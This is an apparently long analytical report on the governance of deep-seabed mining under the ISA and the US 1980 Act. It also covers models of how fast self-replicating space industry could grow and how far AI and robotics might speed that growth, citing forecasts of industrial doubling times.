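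Every private contractor needs a member state to sponsor it and answer for its conduct. The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, holds exploration contracts through one subsidiary that Nauru sponsors and another that Tonga sponsors, which raises the question of who really controls the subsidiaries. Delegates had argued for several sessions over whether to judge "effective control" by ownership and money or by legal authority. They moved towards looking at the facts of each case, which some participants saw as a breakthrough, but they have not agreed on a definition.

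Members have not decided how to share the proceeds. The two models are direct payments to states and a common heritage fund to which states would apply, and members asked their Finance Committee to present the options in 2027. They also could not agree on how to elect the commission that is supposed to work out compensation for countries with mines on land. Some delegates questioned whether there would be much to share. Oceans North, a conservation group, cited modelling in which mines on land would lose $1.9 billion in a peak year of seabed production, far more than the Authority would earn that year. If that is roughly right, compensation alone would exhaust the fund that Pardo expected to transform poor countries' finances.

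Environmental costs are just as hard to settle, because nobody knows enough about deep-sea ecosystems to price the damage. Countries also haven't resolved the rights of nearby coastal states or agreed on which technical standards must exist before the first application. Germany wanted to add standards to that list, while China warned against expanding it indefinitely. Earth Negotiations Bulletin reports that contractors are spending much less on exploration than they had projected, and that they blame the missing exploitation rules.

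By the end of the session, 46 countries had called for a moratorium or a precautionary pause on seabed mining. They have not secured one, and other members want the rules finished quickly so that mining can start. But because the code requires consensus in the Council, a member that wants a pause can get something close to it by not agreeing to the code. Some of these governments intend the delay, though mining companies see it as a failure.

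### The American route

In March 2025, while the Council was in session, The Metals Company announced that its American subsidiary would apply to mine under the 1980 Act rather than wait for the Authority's rules. The Authority's Secretary-General, Leticia Carvalho, replied that any unilateral mining would violate international law. On 24 April, President Trump signed an executive order directing agencies to speed up licences and permits for the international seabed as well as for American waters.

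The old Act was ready for use. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which administers it, had issued rules for exploration licences in 1981 and for commercial permits in 1989, as Canadian Mining Journal's *TMC scores regulatory win in race to mine Pacific seafloor* notes. NOAA had licensed exploration in the 1980s but had never issued a permit to mine. In January 2026 it began accepting a single application for both stages. Before then, companies explored first and applied to mine later.

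The Metals Company has two applications pending, both in the Clarion-Clipperton Zone:

- USA-A covers about 65,000 square kilometres and asks for an exploration licence and a mining permit together. The company's first mining application, in April 2025, covered only 25,000, according to The Metals Company's *NOAA Determines TMC USA’s Consolidated Deep-Seabed Mining Application is in Full Compliance* (2026).
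- USA-B covers about 122,000 square kilometres and asks for an exploration licence only.

NOAA reviews an application in stages whose names are easy to misread. It first checks that the paperwork is complete, which it calls "full compliance". It then certifies that the applicant has the money and skill to do the work and that its plans meet the Act's requirements. Next, it publishes a draft environmental study and takes comments before deciding whether to issue the licence or permit. Despite its title, Investing News Network's *NOAA Approves TMC's Second Deep-Sea Mining License* (2026) reports that USA-B had reached certification in May.

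NOAA found the USA-A application complete in April and published it in August, in its *Deep Seabed Mining* (2026). It was to decide on certification by the end of October. On 3 November it moved the date to mid-December to review more than 1,600 public comments, according to The Metals Company's *TMC Provides Third Quarter 2026 Corporate Update* (2026). A Reuters item in Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026) reads as though the permit were due in December, but the company's update shows that only certification was. NOAA had apparently announced no decision by 4 December. In May the company expected its permit by the end of March 2027. It now expects the permit before its collection system is ready in the last quarter of 2027.

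Conservation groups are trying to slow the process in court. On 30 September the Conservation Council for Hawaiʻi and the Center for Biological Diversity sued NOAA over its certification of a Metals Company exploration application. The Center's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026) presents the plaintiffs' claim that NOAA withheld material the Act required it to make public, including studies of the likely effects and evidence that the company qualifies. The complaint is about American procedure, so even a victory might only require NOAA to repeat a step.

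Other companies are following. *NOAA Advances Deep Sea Minerals Application in Latest U.S. Seabed Mining Move* (Schuler, 2026) describes one whose exploration application passed an early check in June. *ISA moves to challenge US, curb mining race* (Global Times, 2026), a commentary in Chinese state media, refers to more than a dozen applications under review. The United States has also auctioned leases off American Samoa, in American waters, where the Authority has no jurisdiction.

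### Whether the American route is lawful

The United States holds that seabed mining is a freedom of the high seas, like fishing, and that a state that never joined the Convention can license its citizens to do it. Braw (2026) argues in *Mining without rules* that the executive order is contrary to the Convention and may breach customary international law, unwritten rules that bind states because states generally follow them as law. If the ban on appropriating the Area has become custom, it binds the United States too.

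The United States can answer that it has openly claimed this freedom since before the Convention existed, and that a state that consistently objects while a custom is forming is not bound by it. Its opponents can point out that it voted for the 1970 declaration of common heritage. Neither argument clearly settles the matter, and a ruling would help. The Assembly considered asking for one in July 2026. The Authority's legal office had drafted questions on whether non-appropriation is now custom, and whether members must refuse to recognise claims to the Area or rights over minerals taken from it. Russia supported the request and China supported it in principle. Many others thought the questions were too broad or had seen them too late to consider them properly. Members agreed only to keep working on the wording until 2027.

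The American delegation told the Council that it had approved no applications and still supported the development of the Authority's own rules.

### The case before the Seabed Disputes Chamber

The Authority has no power over the United States, but it has contracts with two Metals Company subsidiaries, Nauru Ocean Resources and Tonga Offshore Mining. In January 2026 the Secretary-General asked all 21 contractors whether anything had put them out of compliance with the Convention's rules. All answered no, and two called the request unlawful. Greenpeace told the Council that data gathered under the Authority's contracts had informed the Metals Company group's American applications, but nobody has yet established a breach.

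The two subsidiaries took the Authority to the Seabed Disputes Chamber, the part of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea that hears cases about the Area. They complained that the Authority's technical commission had singled them out for possible non-compliance without notice or reasons. On 18 July the Chamber, in its first contentious cases, unanimously ordered the Authority to give them the information they needed to respond. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer concludes in *ITLOS Seabed Disputes Chamber Grants Provisional Measures In Landmark Case* (2026) that contractors can now challenge the Authority while it is still investigating them.

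The orders protect the companies' right to a fair process but do not decide whether the companies broke their contracts. Two days later the Council extended Nauru Ocean Resources' exploration contract, along with a German and a Chinese one. Several European states stressed that the extension did not prejudge the inquiry. The commission has until the end of the July 2027 session to give the companies the information.

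One corporate group therefore holds sites under the international system while applying to mine outside that system, and so far it has lost nothing by doing both. The Authority was right to follow due process, but an inquiry that may take years is a weak deterrent to a company that hopes to get its American permit before the inquiry ends.

### Why nobody mined in the meantime

No commercial seabed mine had begun operating by November 2026, according to Inside Climate News' *Trump administration sells first deep-sea mining leases for 19 cents an acre* (2026). Pardo feared that the strong would take the seabed while governments talked, but after nearly six decades of talks the nodules are still there. The seabed is therefore a clear example of slow rule-making, but it does not yet show mining getting ahead of the rules.

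The simplest explanation for the lack of seabed mining is that it was unprofitable. Metal prices weakened after the 1970s, mines on land kept expanding, and the Western consortia wound down. American permits were legally available from 1988, but nobody obtained one for more than thirty years. If the missing international rules had been the only obstacle, somebody would probably have sought an American permit much sooner.

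But a national licence may have been worth too little for a bank to lend against, because a company needs other countries to respect its site and buy its metal. Lockheed Martin held old American licences, yet it used a British subsidiary to get contracts from the Authority in 2013 and 2016, which suggests that it valued the international title. Poor economics was probably the main obstacle in the early decades, and legal doubt has mattered more as interest returned. The economics are still unproven. The Metals Company lost $28.4 million in the third quarter of 2026, though by its own forecast even small early volumes would cover operating costs.

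If this is right, the treaty had little to do with why the delay was harmless. The rules could stay unfinished as long as no one with a ship, a plausible business and a willing government wanted to start mining.

### What changed when a company was ready

The prospect of unilateral mining has not hurried the Authority. Sixteen months after the company's announcement, members still had no date for adopting the code. China argued that finishing it was the best answer to unilateralism, while the Deep Sea Conservation Coalition, an alliance of environmental groups, urged members to resist the pressure and declare a moratorium. For each side, the threat was another reason to support what it already wanted. Members had also missed an earlier two-year deadline for the code, which Nauru invoked in 2021.

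The American route has also put the treaty's sharing arrangements at risk before commercial mining has begun. Applications made outside the Convention overlap with about 80,000 square kilometres of seabed that the Authority had reserved, under the parallel system, for the Enterprise and developing countries.

Members still have some leverage, because The Metals Company can't do everything from the United States. Its production ship belongs to Allseas, a Swiss-based contractor, and it may send its first nodules to a plant in Japan. Switzerland and Japan are both parties to the Convention, which forbids them to recognise rights to seabed minerals acquired outside its rules. Braw doubts that insurers and foreign companies will want to take part. The non-recognition rule will have little effect unless Switzerland and Japan enforce it against their own firms. If they did, they could make an American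 permit much less valuable without any ruling against the United States.

Governments would also have some time to decide. The company plans to start with a simplified system and lower output for two years, then bring in a second ship while it converts the first to full capacity. Its eventual target is 12 million tonnes of wet nodules a year. Seabed mining can grow only as fast as someone funds the ships, so governments could still negotiate, sue or withhold recognition after the first cargo. They would have less time if an industry could build its own equipment on site.

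## How fast self-expanding industry in space could grow

If a lunar factory could make more factories from local soil and sunlight, each new factory would speed up the building of the next. Expansion would not have to wait for someone to fund new equipment, as it does in seabed mining. Nobody has built such a factory, so all estimates of how fast this industry could grow come from models. The estimates differ widely, mostly because the models are based on different assumptions about what the machines could make for themselves.

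### Seed mass, closure and doubling time

A self-replicating machine can make a copy of itself, which can make further copies. The mathematician John von Neumann was the first to study the idea seriously. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) describes his simplest version, a machine in a "sea" of spare parts. The machine follows a tape of instructions to pick up parts one at a time, check that each is the right one and join them together. It then copies the tape into the new machine and switches it on.

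The logic is sound, but von Neumann's machine is supplied with ready-made parts. A factory on the Moon would have to make its own parts, the tools to make them, and the tools to make those tools. Its closure, the share of its own parts that it can make, can be misleading when measured by mass, because computer chips weigh very little but an automated factory cannot run without them.

*Guided Self Replicating Factory for Colonization of Solar System* (2021) defines the seed mass as the mass of the smallest factory that can make everything needed for its own growth. The new equipment doesn't have to be an exact copy of the old. The factory has doubled when its mass, power supply and output of machines have all doubled.

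If the doubling time stays constant, the mass of the industry after t years is

M(t) = M₀ × 2^(t/T)

where M₀ is the seed mass and T is the doubling time in years. A 100-tonne seed that doubles every year becomes about 100 million tonnes after twenty years. The same seed doubling every five years reaches only 1,600 tonnes.

The doubling time (T, in years) depends on how much new equipment each tonne of existing equipment makes in a year (p) and how much of each tonne wears out in a year (d). For steady growth, T = 0.69 / (p − d). An industry that makes half its own mass every year doubles in 1.4 years if nothing wears out, doubles in 2.3 years if a fifth of it wears out annually, and doesn't grow if half of it does.

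### The 1980 lunar factory

The first detailed design came from a NASA-sponsored summer study at the University of Santa Clara in 1980, whose report Freitas and Gilbreath edited. The team proposed landing a 100-tonne seed factory on the Moon. It would use only local materials and established processing methods, and people on Earth would control and reprogram it. Later factories could be larger or follow an improved design.

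The masses included 12 tonnes of paving robots, 4.4 tonnes of mining robots and 4 tonnes of assembly and repair robots. To deal with closure, the team proposed that designers repeatedly look for things the factory could not make, add equipment to make them, and then check what that equipment needed in turn.

The design did not reach full closure. According to Metzger (2016), in *Space Development and Space Science Together, an Historic Opportunity*, the 100-tonne factory could make only 80 per cent of its own parts, so each new factory would need 20 tonnes of parts from Earth. That is manageable for one factory, but doubling a group of 1,000 would take 20,000 tonnes of imports. The study's journal abstract, also titled *Advanced automation for space missions*, describes an assessment of which technologies would make such missions feasible by the end of the century. No such missions had taken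 place by then, which is a reason for caution about the dates in later proposals.

### From 7.7 tonnes to a self-sufficient industry

Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues (2016), in *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization*, proposed starting with a much smaller seed of equipment that cannot replicate itself and letting each generation build a more capable one. At the prices they used, launching a 100-tonne seed to low Earth orbit, along with the fuel and vehicles to land it, would have cost about $4 billion, compared with $0.5 billion for a 12-tonne seed.

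The first set of equipment weighs about 7.7 tonnes and consists of a power station, five small excavators, two chemical plants, a metals refinery, a machine that makes solar cells, eight 3D printers and three humanoid robots. Every hour, they together turn about 20 kilograms of lunar soil into 4 kilograms of parts. People on Earth steer the robots at first, despite a delay of about 2.5 seconds, and the robots gradually begin to work on their own.

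The second set is worse than the first in some ways, because the early refinery can make only poor alloys, so the machines have to be heavier to be strong enough. Metzger and colleagues call this a "crudeness factor". Their model has six generations but seven sets, because Generation 2 comes in two parts.

| Set | Mass compared with the Earth-built version | What it adds | Source of electronics |
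|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1 | Gases, water, crude metals, ceramics, solar cells | Earth |
| 2.0 | 2.5 times | More output of the same products | Earth, as finished boxes |
| 2.5 | 2.5 times | Plastics, rubbers, some chemicals | Mostly Earth, with simple components from the Moon |
| 3.0 | 1.5 times | More chemicals, fabrics, 80 tonnes of construction equipment | 90 per cent from the Moon, chips from Earth |
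| 4.0 | 1 | Dust-free laboratories and chip-making machines | 95 per cent from the Moon |
| 5.0 | 1 | Factories for chips and robots, ships for the asteroid belt | 99 per cent from the Moon |
| 6.0 | 1 | Everything the industry needs | Entirely from the Moon |

The model is a spreadsheet that balances mass, energy and production time for each set. Most sets are retired when the next is complete, but their solar cells and robots stay in use. In the main run, every printer works at full speed. The project lands 41 tonnes of hardware in total and ends with up to 40,000 tonnes of equipment and as many as 100,000 humanoid robots. A second run uses half the capacity to reduce imports of electronics. It needs only 12 tonnes from Earth, including the first set, and ends with 156 tonnes of equipment and 60 robots.

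### How long each doubling takes

Metzger and colleagues don't state a doubling time for this stage, but the growth formula gives one. Growing from 7.7 to 40,000 tonnes takes 12.3 doublings, so the doubling time T is the number of years divided by 12.3. The number of years is less clear, because the abstract gives about 20, while seven sets at two-year intervals put the last one 12 years after the first. The starting mass could also include everything launched from Earth, since part of the growth is imported.

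| Run | Starting mass | Final mass | Doublings | T over 12 years | T over 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 7.7 t | 40,000 t | 12.3 | 1.0 years | 1.6 years |
| Full speed, counting all launches | 41 t | 40,000 t | 9.9 | 1.2 years | 2.0 years |
| Half speed | 7.7 t | 156 t | 4.3 | 2.8 years | 4.6 years |
| Half speed, counting all launches | 12 t | 156 t | 3.7 | 3.2 years | 5.4 years |

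One to two years is therefore a reasonable estimate from the main run. The half-speed figures do not measure how fast the industry could grow, because its operators hold it near 100 tonnes until it can make its own electronics.

Even 40,000 tonnes would not be a decisive amount of productive capacity. Metzger and colleagues put the energy use of the fifth set at 10¹⁵ joules a year, or about 32 megawatts on average, which is less than many single power stations produce. They assume that the industry then triples every year, which means doubling every 7.6 months, and that within 11 years it passes the energy use of the United States, about a hundred thousand times higher. The industry would triple each year if every set made two more and kept working, but in the earlier stage of their model, most equipment is retired after two years. The same growth would take 17 years at a doubling time of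 one year, 33 years at two and 83 years at five.

### What the growth rate depends on

The most important number in the model is the mass of the equipment divided by the rate at which it makes new equipment. The main run assumes that each printer makes half a kilogram of parts an hour, which Metzger and colleagues call a high estimate. Commercial printers at the time made 0.10 to 0.15 kilograms an hour. In *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth*, Turyshev (2026) recalculated the output of the first set of equipment and got 24.5 tonnes of parts a year at the assumed speed, but only 4.91 tonnes at 0.1 kilograms an hour. A second set two and a half times as heavy as the first weighs about 19 tonnes, so printing it would take nine months at the assumed speed and almost four years at the slower one.

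Metzger and colleagues found that slow printers could make a generation last up to ten years, while machines broke down and the wages of operators on Earth added up. Six generations of that length would take sixty years. They expect to avoid this by printing moulds and casting parts in aluminium or iron, which they think could easily reach one kilogram an hour. That is plausible, since foundries on Earth work much faster than printers, but they did not test it.

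Adding more printers helps only up to a point, because each printer is also something that the industry has to make. With a very large number of them, everything else in the set becomes negligible, and the reproduction time approaches the time that one printer needs to print its own mass. Metzger and colleagues put this at about three months for a 300-kilogram printer that makes 0.1 kilograms an hour and runs 70 per cent of the time. Those inputs actually give about six:

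300 kg ÷ (0.1 kg/h × 0.7) ≈ 4,290 hours ≈ 179 days

Three months is close to the answer for the smaller, 169-kilogram printer, so the paper may have used the wrong mass. With the crudeness factor of 2.5, the limit for making the second generation becomes almost 15 months, rather than the paper's 7.5. The error makes slow printers look about twice as good as they are, but it does not affect the main run, which uses faster printers and the mass of the whole set.

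Sunlight matters almost as much. On a few high places near the lunar poles, solar panels that turn with the Sun might power the machines for 70 per cent of each lunar day-night cycle, compared with 40 per cent nearer the equator. In the model, this difference changes net growth more than tenfold because it compounds. Each set of machines nearer the equator makes only 57 per cent as much as it would at a polar site, so after six such steps the industry is about a thirtieth of the size. The polar sites are therefore worth far more to a self-expanding industry than to a single mine, and operators would have a strong reason to take them first.

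The speed of the robots affects how much has to come from Earth. If assembly takes three times as long as assumed, the project can either use more robots early on, which raises the mass launched to about 83 tonnes, or keep the same number and accept a delay of six to eight years.

In the model, relying on imported chips does not limit growth at first, but the mass to be launched eventually becomes too large to sustain. Suppose an industry of 40,000 tonnes doubles every year and imports 1 per cent of its new mass as chips. It needs 400 tonnes from Earth in the first year and about 410,000 in the eleventh. At some point it must either make its own chips or grow no faster than launches from Earth do.

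### Taking Mercury apart

The most extreme estimate comes from Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*. They wanted to know whether a civilisation could send probes to every galaxy within reach, as part of a puzzle about why nobody has seen aliens. The launches would need a great deal of energy, so they considered dismantling Mercury and turning it into a swarm of solar collectors around the Sun. (The six hours in the title are how long the full swarm would need to power the launches in their most demanding case. Building the swarm takes much longer.)

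Their calculation of the building time rests on five assumptions:

- The work starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury.
- A third of the sunlight that the collectors catch becomes useful power back on Mercury.
- A tenth of that power lifts material into space, and the rest goes on processing or losses.
- Turning the material into working collectors in the right orbit takes five years.
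- Half of the planet's material is suitable.

On these assumptions, dismantling Mercury takes 31 years and 85 days, and most of the mass leaves in the last four years. The collecting area grows from 1 to about 4 × 10¹⁶ square kilometres, which is 55 doublings, so the average doubling time is just under seven months. The area can double this quickly even though each round takes five years, because the first square kilometre delivers about 3 gigawatts, and in five years a tenth of that power lifts enough material for several hundred more. At that rate, only about six rounds are needed.

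The calculation therefore treats energy as the main limit. It assumes that the diggers, refineries and factories always keep up, although in Metzger and colleagues' model their manufacturing speed is what limits growth. Armstrong and Sandberg justify this by assuming that people can eventually automate any task they can perform, and they expect self-replicating machines within the next few millennia. They present the work as a study of what physics allows, and think it unlikely that humanity would focus on such a project. They also cite Freitas's 1980 design for a self-replicating probe, which would weigh 500 tonnes and take 500 years to copy itself, largely because it would gather fuel slowly.

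Heat is another problem for the last four years of the schedule. Taking Mercury apart against its own gravity requires 1.8 × 10³⁰ joules. If only an equal amount of energy became heat at the surface during those years, the planet would have to glow at about 7,600 kelvin, hotter than the surface of the Sun, to shed it. Holding the surface to 1,000 kelvin would stretch the job to more than 13,000 years, unless the builders added enormous radiators or did most of the processing elsewhere. Even at 1,000 kelvin, the industry could put over a million times the energy use of the United States into lifting material alone. The heat limit rules out the 31-year schedule as stated, but the industry could be decisive for every purpose that matters to a treaty long before it reached that limit.

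### What nobody has shown yet

Chip-making is the hardest part of full closure. Metzger and colleagues expect robots to build lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, as easily on the Moon as people build them on Earth. But on Earth those machines depend on a long chain of specialised suppliers, and lunar robots would have to replace that chain as well as do the final assembly. Metzger and colleagues do set a somewhat lower standard for early lunar chips, which would have fewer transistors than those from Earth. Turyshev is more sceptical, pointing out that a factory that makes 99 per cent of its mass locally can still depend completely on the last 1 per cent, such as electronics, seals and catalysts.

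*Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) proposes a way round some of this. Engineers would choose simple machines and a few common minerals that each serve several purposes, rather than recreate Earth's industry, and would add material from asteroids to reach full closure. This is probably the most promising reply, but nobody has yet run a factory on this principle. *Autonomous Restructuring of Asteroids into Rotating Space Stations* (2023) shows how easily a gap can remain. It aims to turn an asteroid into the frame of a habitat with no further supplies from Earth, but many of the tools, including the lenses that focus sunlight, are too sophisticated for its machines to make. These tools have to come in the first shipment, which limits how far the process can go.

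Until a space industry closes these gaps, somebody on Earth can stop its growth by withholding parts. *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off Earth Autonomy* (2026) predicts that this dependence will decline gradually and last through most of the build-up. It describes no obvious shortage of raw materials on a body such as Mars, and attributes the difficulty to robotics, robust manufacturing and high-precision supply chains.

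Wear and repair are the second weakness. Metzger and colleagues allow for some wear by retiring most equipment after one generation, which they consider conservative. But Metzger later conceded that the model might prove far too simple if hardware failed and nobody was there to repair it, which is one reason he wants a crewed outpost alongside the machines. Wear also matters when equipment is delivered at a steady rate instead of expanding itself. In Turyshev's example, adding 3,000 tonnes of equipment a year would complete a settlement in nine years if nothing wore out, and in about 13 with realistic losses. At 1,000 tonnes a year, the settlement never reaches its planned size, because annual losses grow to equal the additions before it gets there.

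Processing lunar ore is also largely untested. When Metzger and colleagues wrote, NASA had field-tested only basic oxygen production, on a volcano in Hawaii. Turyshev describes later experiments on Earth that extracted oxygen and mixed metals from imitation lunar soil at 950°C. The metal would still need refining before anyone could build reliable machines from it. Extracting water is harder from poorer deposits. Turyshev estimates that producing 100 tonnes of water a year means processing 2,500 tonnes of ground if it contains 5 per cent ice, but 12,500 tonnes if it contains 1 per cent, with three times the energy per kilogram of water.

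No factory has achieved full closure. The closest example Metzger cites is a Fanuc plant in Japan where robots build about 50 robots a day, sometimes unsupervised for a month. But like von Neumann's machine, the plant gets its parts from outside.

### Newer estimates of robot growth

Recent models mostly concern industry on Earth, which already has the mines, chip plants and repair shops that a lunar industry would lack. *The industrial explosion* estimates that fully automated factories using current physical technology could replicate themselves about once a year, provided AI did all the mental work. Forethought's *How fast is post AGI growth*, an interview with a physicist, also estimates that industry could double roughly every year if labour were free. That estimate comes from input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others and so show how much of its own output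 an economy needs in order to expand.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that the number of robots might double within months, because a robot can work around five times the hours of a full-time employee and so could quickly earn enough to pay for another. The paper adds that if advanced technology ever allowed robots to copy themselves as fast as fruit flies do, industry might expand at a similar pace. That last step is speculative. The estimates of about a year are more useful here because they start from real industries. They agree with Metzger and colleagues' main run, which started from a list of machines, but this agreement is weaker support than it looks because both approaches assume there is no shortage of capable labour.

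*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) questions that assumption. It argues that moving and handling objects takes far more computation than reasoning does, and in its worked example machines take over physical work about 80 years after mental work. The gap depends heavily on the inputs. The example has computing power growing at 20 per cent a year, much more slowly than computing for AI has grown recently, and if it doubled every year the gap would shrink to about 23 years. The paper still seems right that physical work will be automated later than mental work. An industry in space needs robots that can do skilled repairs in unfamiliar places, and abundant machine reasoning alone would not provide them.

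A doubling time of one or two years is therefore a reasonable estimate for an industry that already has full closure and capable robots, but it is little help in predicting when such an industry could exist. Turyshev thinks pilot plants for space resources are credible within 10 to 20 years, and that broad industrial renewal would take further decades of development. Progress during that period might be hard to see. In Metzger and colleagues' half-speed run, the industry stays near 100 tonnes for years while it develops the ability to make its own electronics, and grows rapidly only afterwards. The range of parts an industry still imports would be a better indicator of an approaching boom than its size.

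## What AI changes, and where space extraction stands in 2026

A space industry could double every year or two only if it had capable robots and could make all its own parts, and neither condition holds yet. AI could bring both closer, but how much closer depends on whether it speeds up designing the equipment, running it far from Earth without supervision, or manufacturing it in quantity.

### Design, operation and manufacture

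AI is likely to speed up design the most. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that AI able to do the work of human researchers could compress a century of technological progress into less than a decade. It estimates that human research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year, while AI research effort would grow at least 25-fold a year if the trends of early 2025 continued, because the cost of running a model of given ability was falling about tenfold a year and the computing power available to run models was growing about 2.5-fold. It predicts faster progress in subjects that advance through reasoning or simulation than in those that depend on slow or expensive experiments.

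Tests on the Moon are slow and expensive, which limits how much AI can speed up the development of lunar mining. NASA plans to launch PROMISE, a rover that will look for ice near the south pole, in late 2028 for an 18-month mission, so its full results should arrive in about mid-2030. An AI system might design a better ice drill in an afternoon, but engineers would still have to wait to learn what kind of ground it would be drilling. Suppose, for illustration, that a lunar mining system takes ten years to develop, with three for design and seven for testing, building and launching. If AI made the design work ten times faster, the project would still take 7.3 years.

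Unsupervised operation matters less on the Moon than farther away. People on Earth can steer lunar machines despite the short delay, and operators have used remote manipulators to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s. On the Moon, autonomy would mainly save wages and time. In the main asteroid belt, a round-trip signal takes roughly half an hour to an hour, so a machine that jams has to fix itself. As a modest first step, PROMISE will carry a radiation-tolerant computer and software for working more independently.

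Manufacturing is the hardest part to speed up with software alone. A company can copy a trained AI model almost instantly, but every robot needs motors, gears, wiring and a factory to assemble them. AI might make those factories cheaper or better run, but the first ones have to be built with the machines and workers that exist today.

### Long tasks and AI research

The best evidence that AI can work alone for long periods comes from software. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reviews what AI companies have published about their recent models. On optimisation problems, the models generally beat people who had 8 to 40 hours for the same task, but they solve few complex debugging problems. That weakness would matter at a remote mine, where much of the job is finding out why something has stopped, although debugging software is only loosely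 comparable to repairing machinery.

AI also appears to contribute to AI research. In tests by Anthropic, an AI company, its Claude Mythos Preview model made better research decisions than human researchers 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 per cent for the Claude models of 2025. Anthropic's staff estimated that the model made them about four times as productive. Technical workers surveyed by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, put their own gains at 1.4 to 2 times.

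Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and they warn that benchmark questions differ from the problems that arise in training a real model. The two common measures of overall ability also have flaws: METR's time horizon, which gives the length of task a model can complete, and the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts many benchmark results on a single scale.

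Their main question is whether AI now helps AI research enough for progress to keep accelerating with no additional researchers or computing power. They call this a self-sustaining acceleration, and it requires

r × e × c > 1

where r is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by that of research effort, e is the extra research effort that comes from one more point on the Epoch index, and c measures how strongly capabilities respond to more efficient algorithms. They put r at about 1, because efficiency and effort have both roughly tripled each year, and c at about 6.5. The value of e therefore has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent.

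To estimate e, they take the fourfold gain at face value and spread it over the 16 index points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. This gives about 9 per cent a point, so the feedback loop was not yet self-sustaining. The margin is less secure than it looks, since the 9 per cent is an average over a period in which the returns were probably rising. There is also almost no direct evidence for e, partly because companies do not publish what they spend on running AI as a researcher. OpenAI did report in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months.

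For space industry, the threshold matters less than their model's distinction between the narrow skills that improve AI research and the broad skills that the rest of the economy needs. They show that the narrow skills could accelerate alone. AI would then improve rapidly at tasks that a computer can check quickly, such as coding and mathematics, but slowly at messier work such as fixing an excavator in lunar dust, where each attempt takes time and can break equipment.

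### Robots and the factories that make them

Robots are far behind software. Factories made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, and output has been doubling every six months, according to *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026). But most of these robots cannot do much useful work, and customers buy them mainly for research or marketing. Manufacturers sell about 570,000 robotic arms a year, a type of robot that factories have used for decades. At the recent growth rate, annual sales of these arms would take about eight years to double.

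Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, is more optimistic about what robots can learn. Engineers used to program every movement of an industrial arm in advance. Robots trained on recordings of people operating machines by remote control can now fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes, using ordinary cameras and simple grippers. This is real progress, because poor control held robots back more than a lack of strength or precision did. These tasks are still far from the skilled repair work that a lunar factory would need.

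Denain and Rivière also ask what would happen if robots suddenly became good enough to replace most manual workers, setting off a rush of orders at the end of 2027. The first constraint would be building new factories, which takes six to nine months in China at best and two years or more in most Western countries. The next would be a shortage of reducers, the precision gears that let a small motor move a heavy limb. Existing reducer factories could supply about 500,000 humanoids a year. Denain and Rivière conclude that by the end of 2030 the world could clearly be making humanoids at a rate of 1.5 to 3 million a year, and plausibly 5 to 10 million.

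Their historical cases show similar delays. The United States took four years to build a synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing during the Second World War, despite enormous government funding. Even perfect robot software would therefore not produce a large robot workforce for several years, though their estimates assume that human workers run the factories and leave out robots that build more robots, which would speed up the later stages. But several years is short compared with the time states have taken to agree on licences and shares.

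### The industrial explosion argument

Binder and the research organisation Forethought argue that very fast growth would follow this initial delay. Today, a country that doubled its number of factories would have no workers for the new ones, so countries consume most of what they produce and use much of the rest to replace worn-out equipment. If AI did the mental work and robots the manual work, an economy could manufacture workers and put most of its output into expansion. A $30,000 robot that worked around the clock in place of someone earning $30 an hour would pay for itself in about six weeks.

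The limit on growth would then be how fast the machines could reproduce themselves. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, which sets out the calculation behind Binder's article, combines US input-output tables for about 400 industries with data on how much equipment each industry holds and how quickly it wears out. From these figures it is possible to calculate the fastest rate at which all the industries could expand together if they reinvested everything they made. With factories working at emergency intensity, the answer is 0.788 a year, which gives a doubling time of

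0.69 ÷ 0.788 ≈ 0.88 years, or between ten and eleven months.

*The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* assumes production methods can change to suit robots and reaches a faster central estimate. The results depend on the assumptions as follows.

| Assumption | Doubling time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Production methods adapted to cheap robot labour | 4–8 months | *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* |
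| Methods of 2017, everything reinvested | About 1 year | Binder |
| Half of output reinvested | 20 months | Binder |
| No fossil fuels, at today's production costs | Closer to 2 years than 1 | Binder |
| Robots and computing cost ten times more, factories keep current hours | Just over 2 years | *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* |
| First doubling, starting from today's economy | Several years | Binder |

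The first doubling is slow because today's economy makes few robots and is short of the machine tools needed to build more. Electricity generation would take about four years to double, and another two to double again.

All these figures assume that machines can do essentially all the work. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* acknowledges that economists who expect slow growth are in effect predicting that full automation won't happen, and that they may be right. Binder thinks current systems are not close to artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means AI that can do human work at a competitive cost. Readers of the series also asked whether anyone could double the production of advanced chips every year. The reply was that chips are a small share of the equipment needed, but that the question needed closer study.

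Slower forecasts are common, but they address different questions. Most economists expect AI to add a few percentage points to growth at best. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten reported that AI had had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three. The survey is good evidence of how slowly firms have adopted AI, but not much of a guide to what would happen if AI could do everyone's job.

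Forecasters who considered faster progress directly were also cautious. In August 2025, METR published estimates of the chance that growth in effective compute would triple by 2029. Effective compute is the computing power used to train AI, adjusted for better algorithms. The median estimate was 20 per cent among experts and 8 per cent among superforecasters, who have excellent forecasting records. In May 2026, Jack Clark of Anthropic was much bolder, giving a 60 per cent chance that an AI system able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. His forecast is more recent, but he works for a company that is trying to build such systems.

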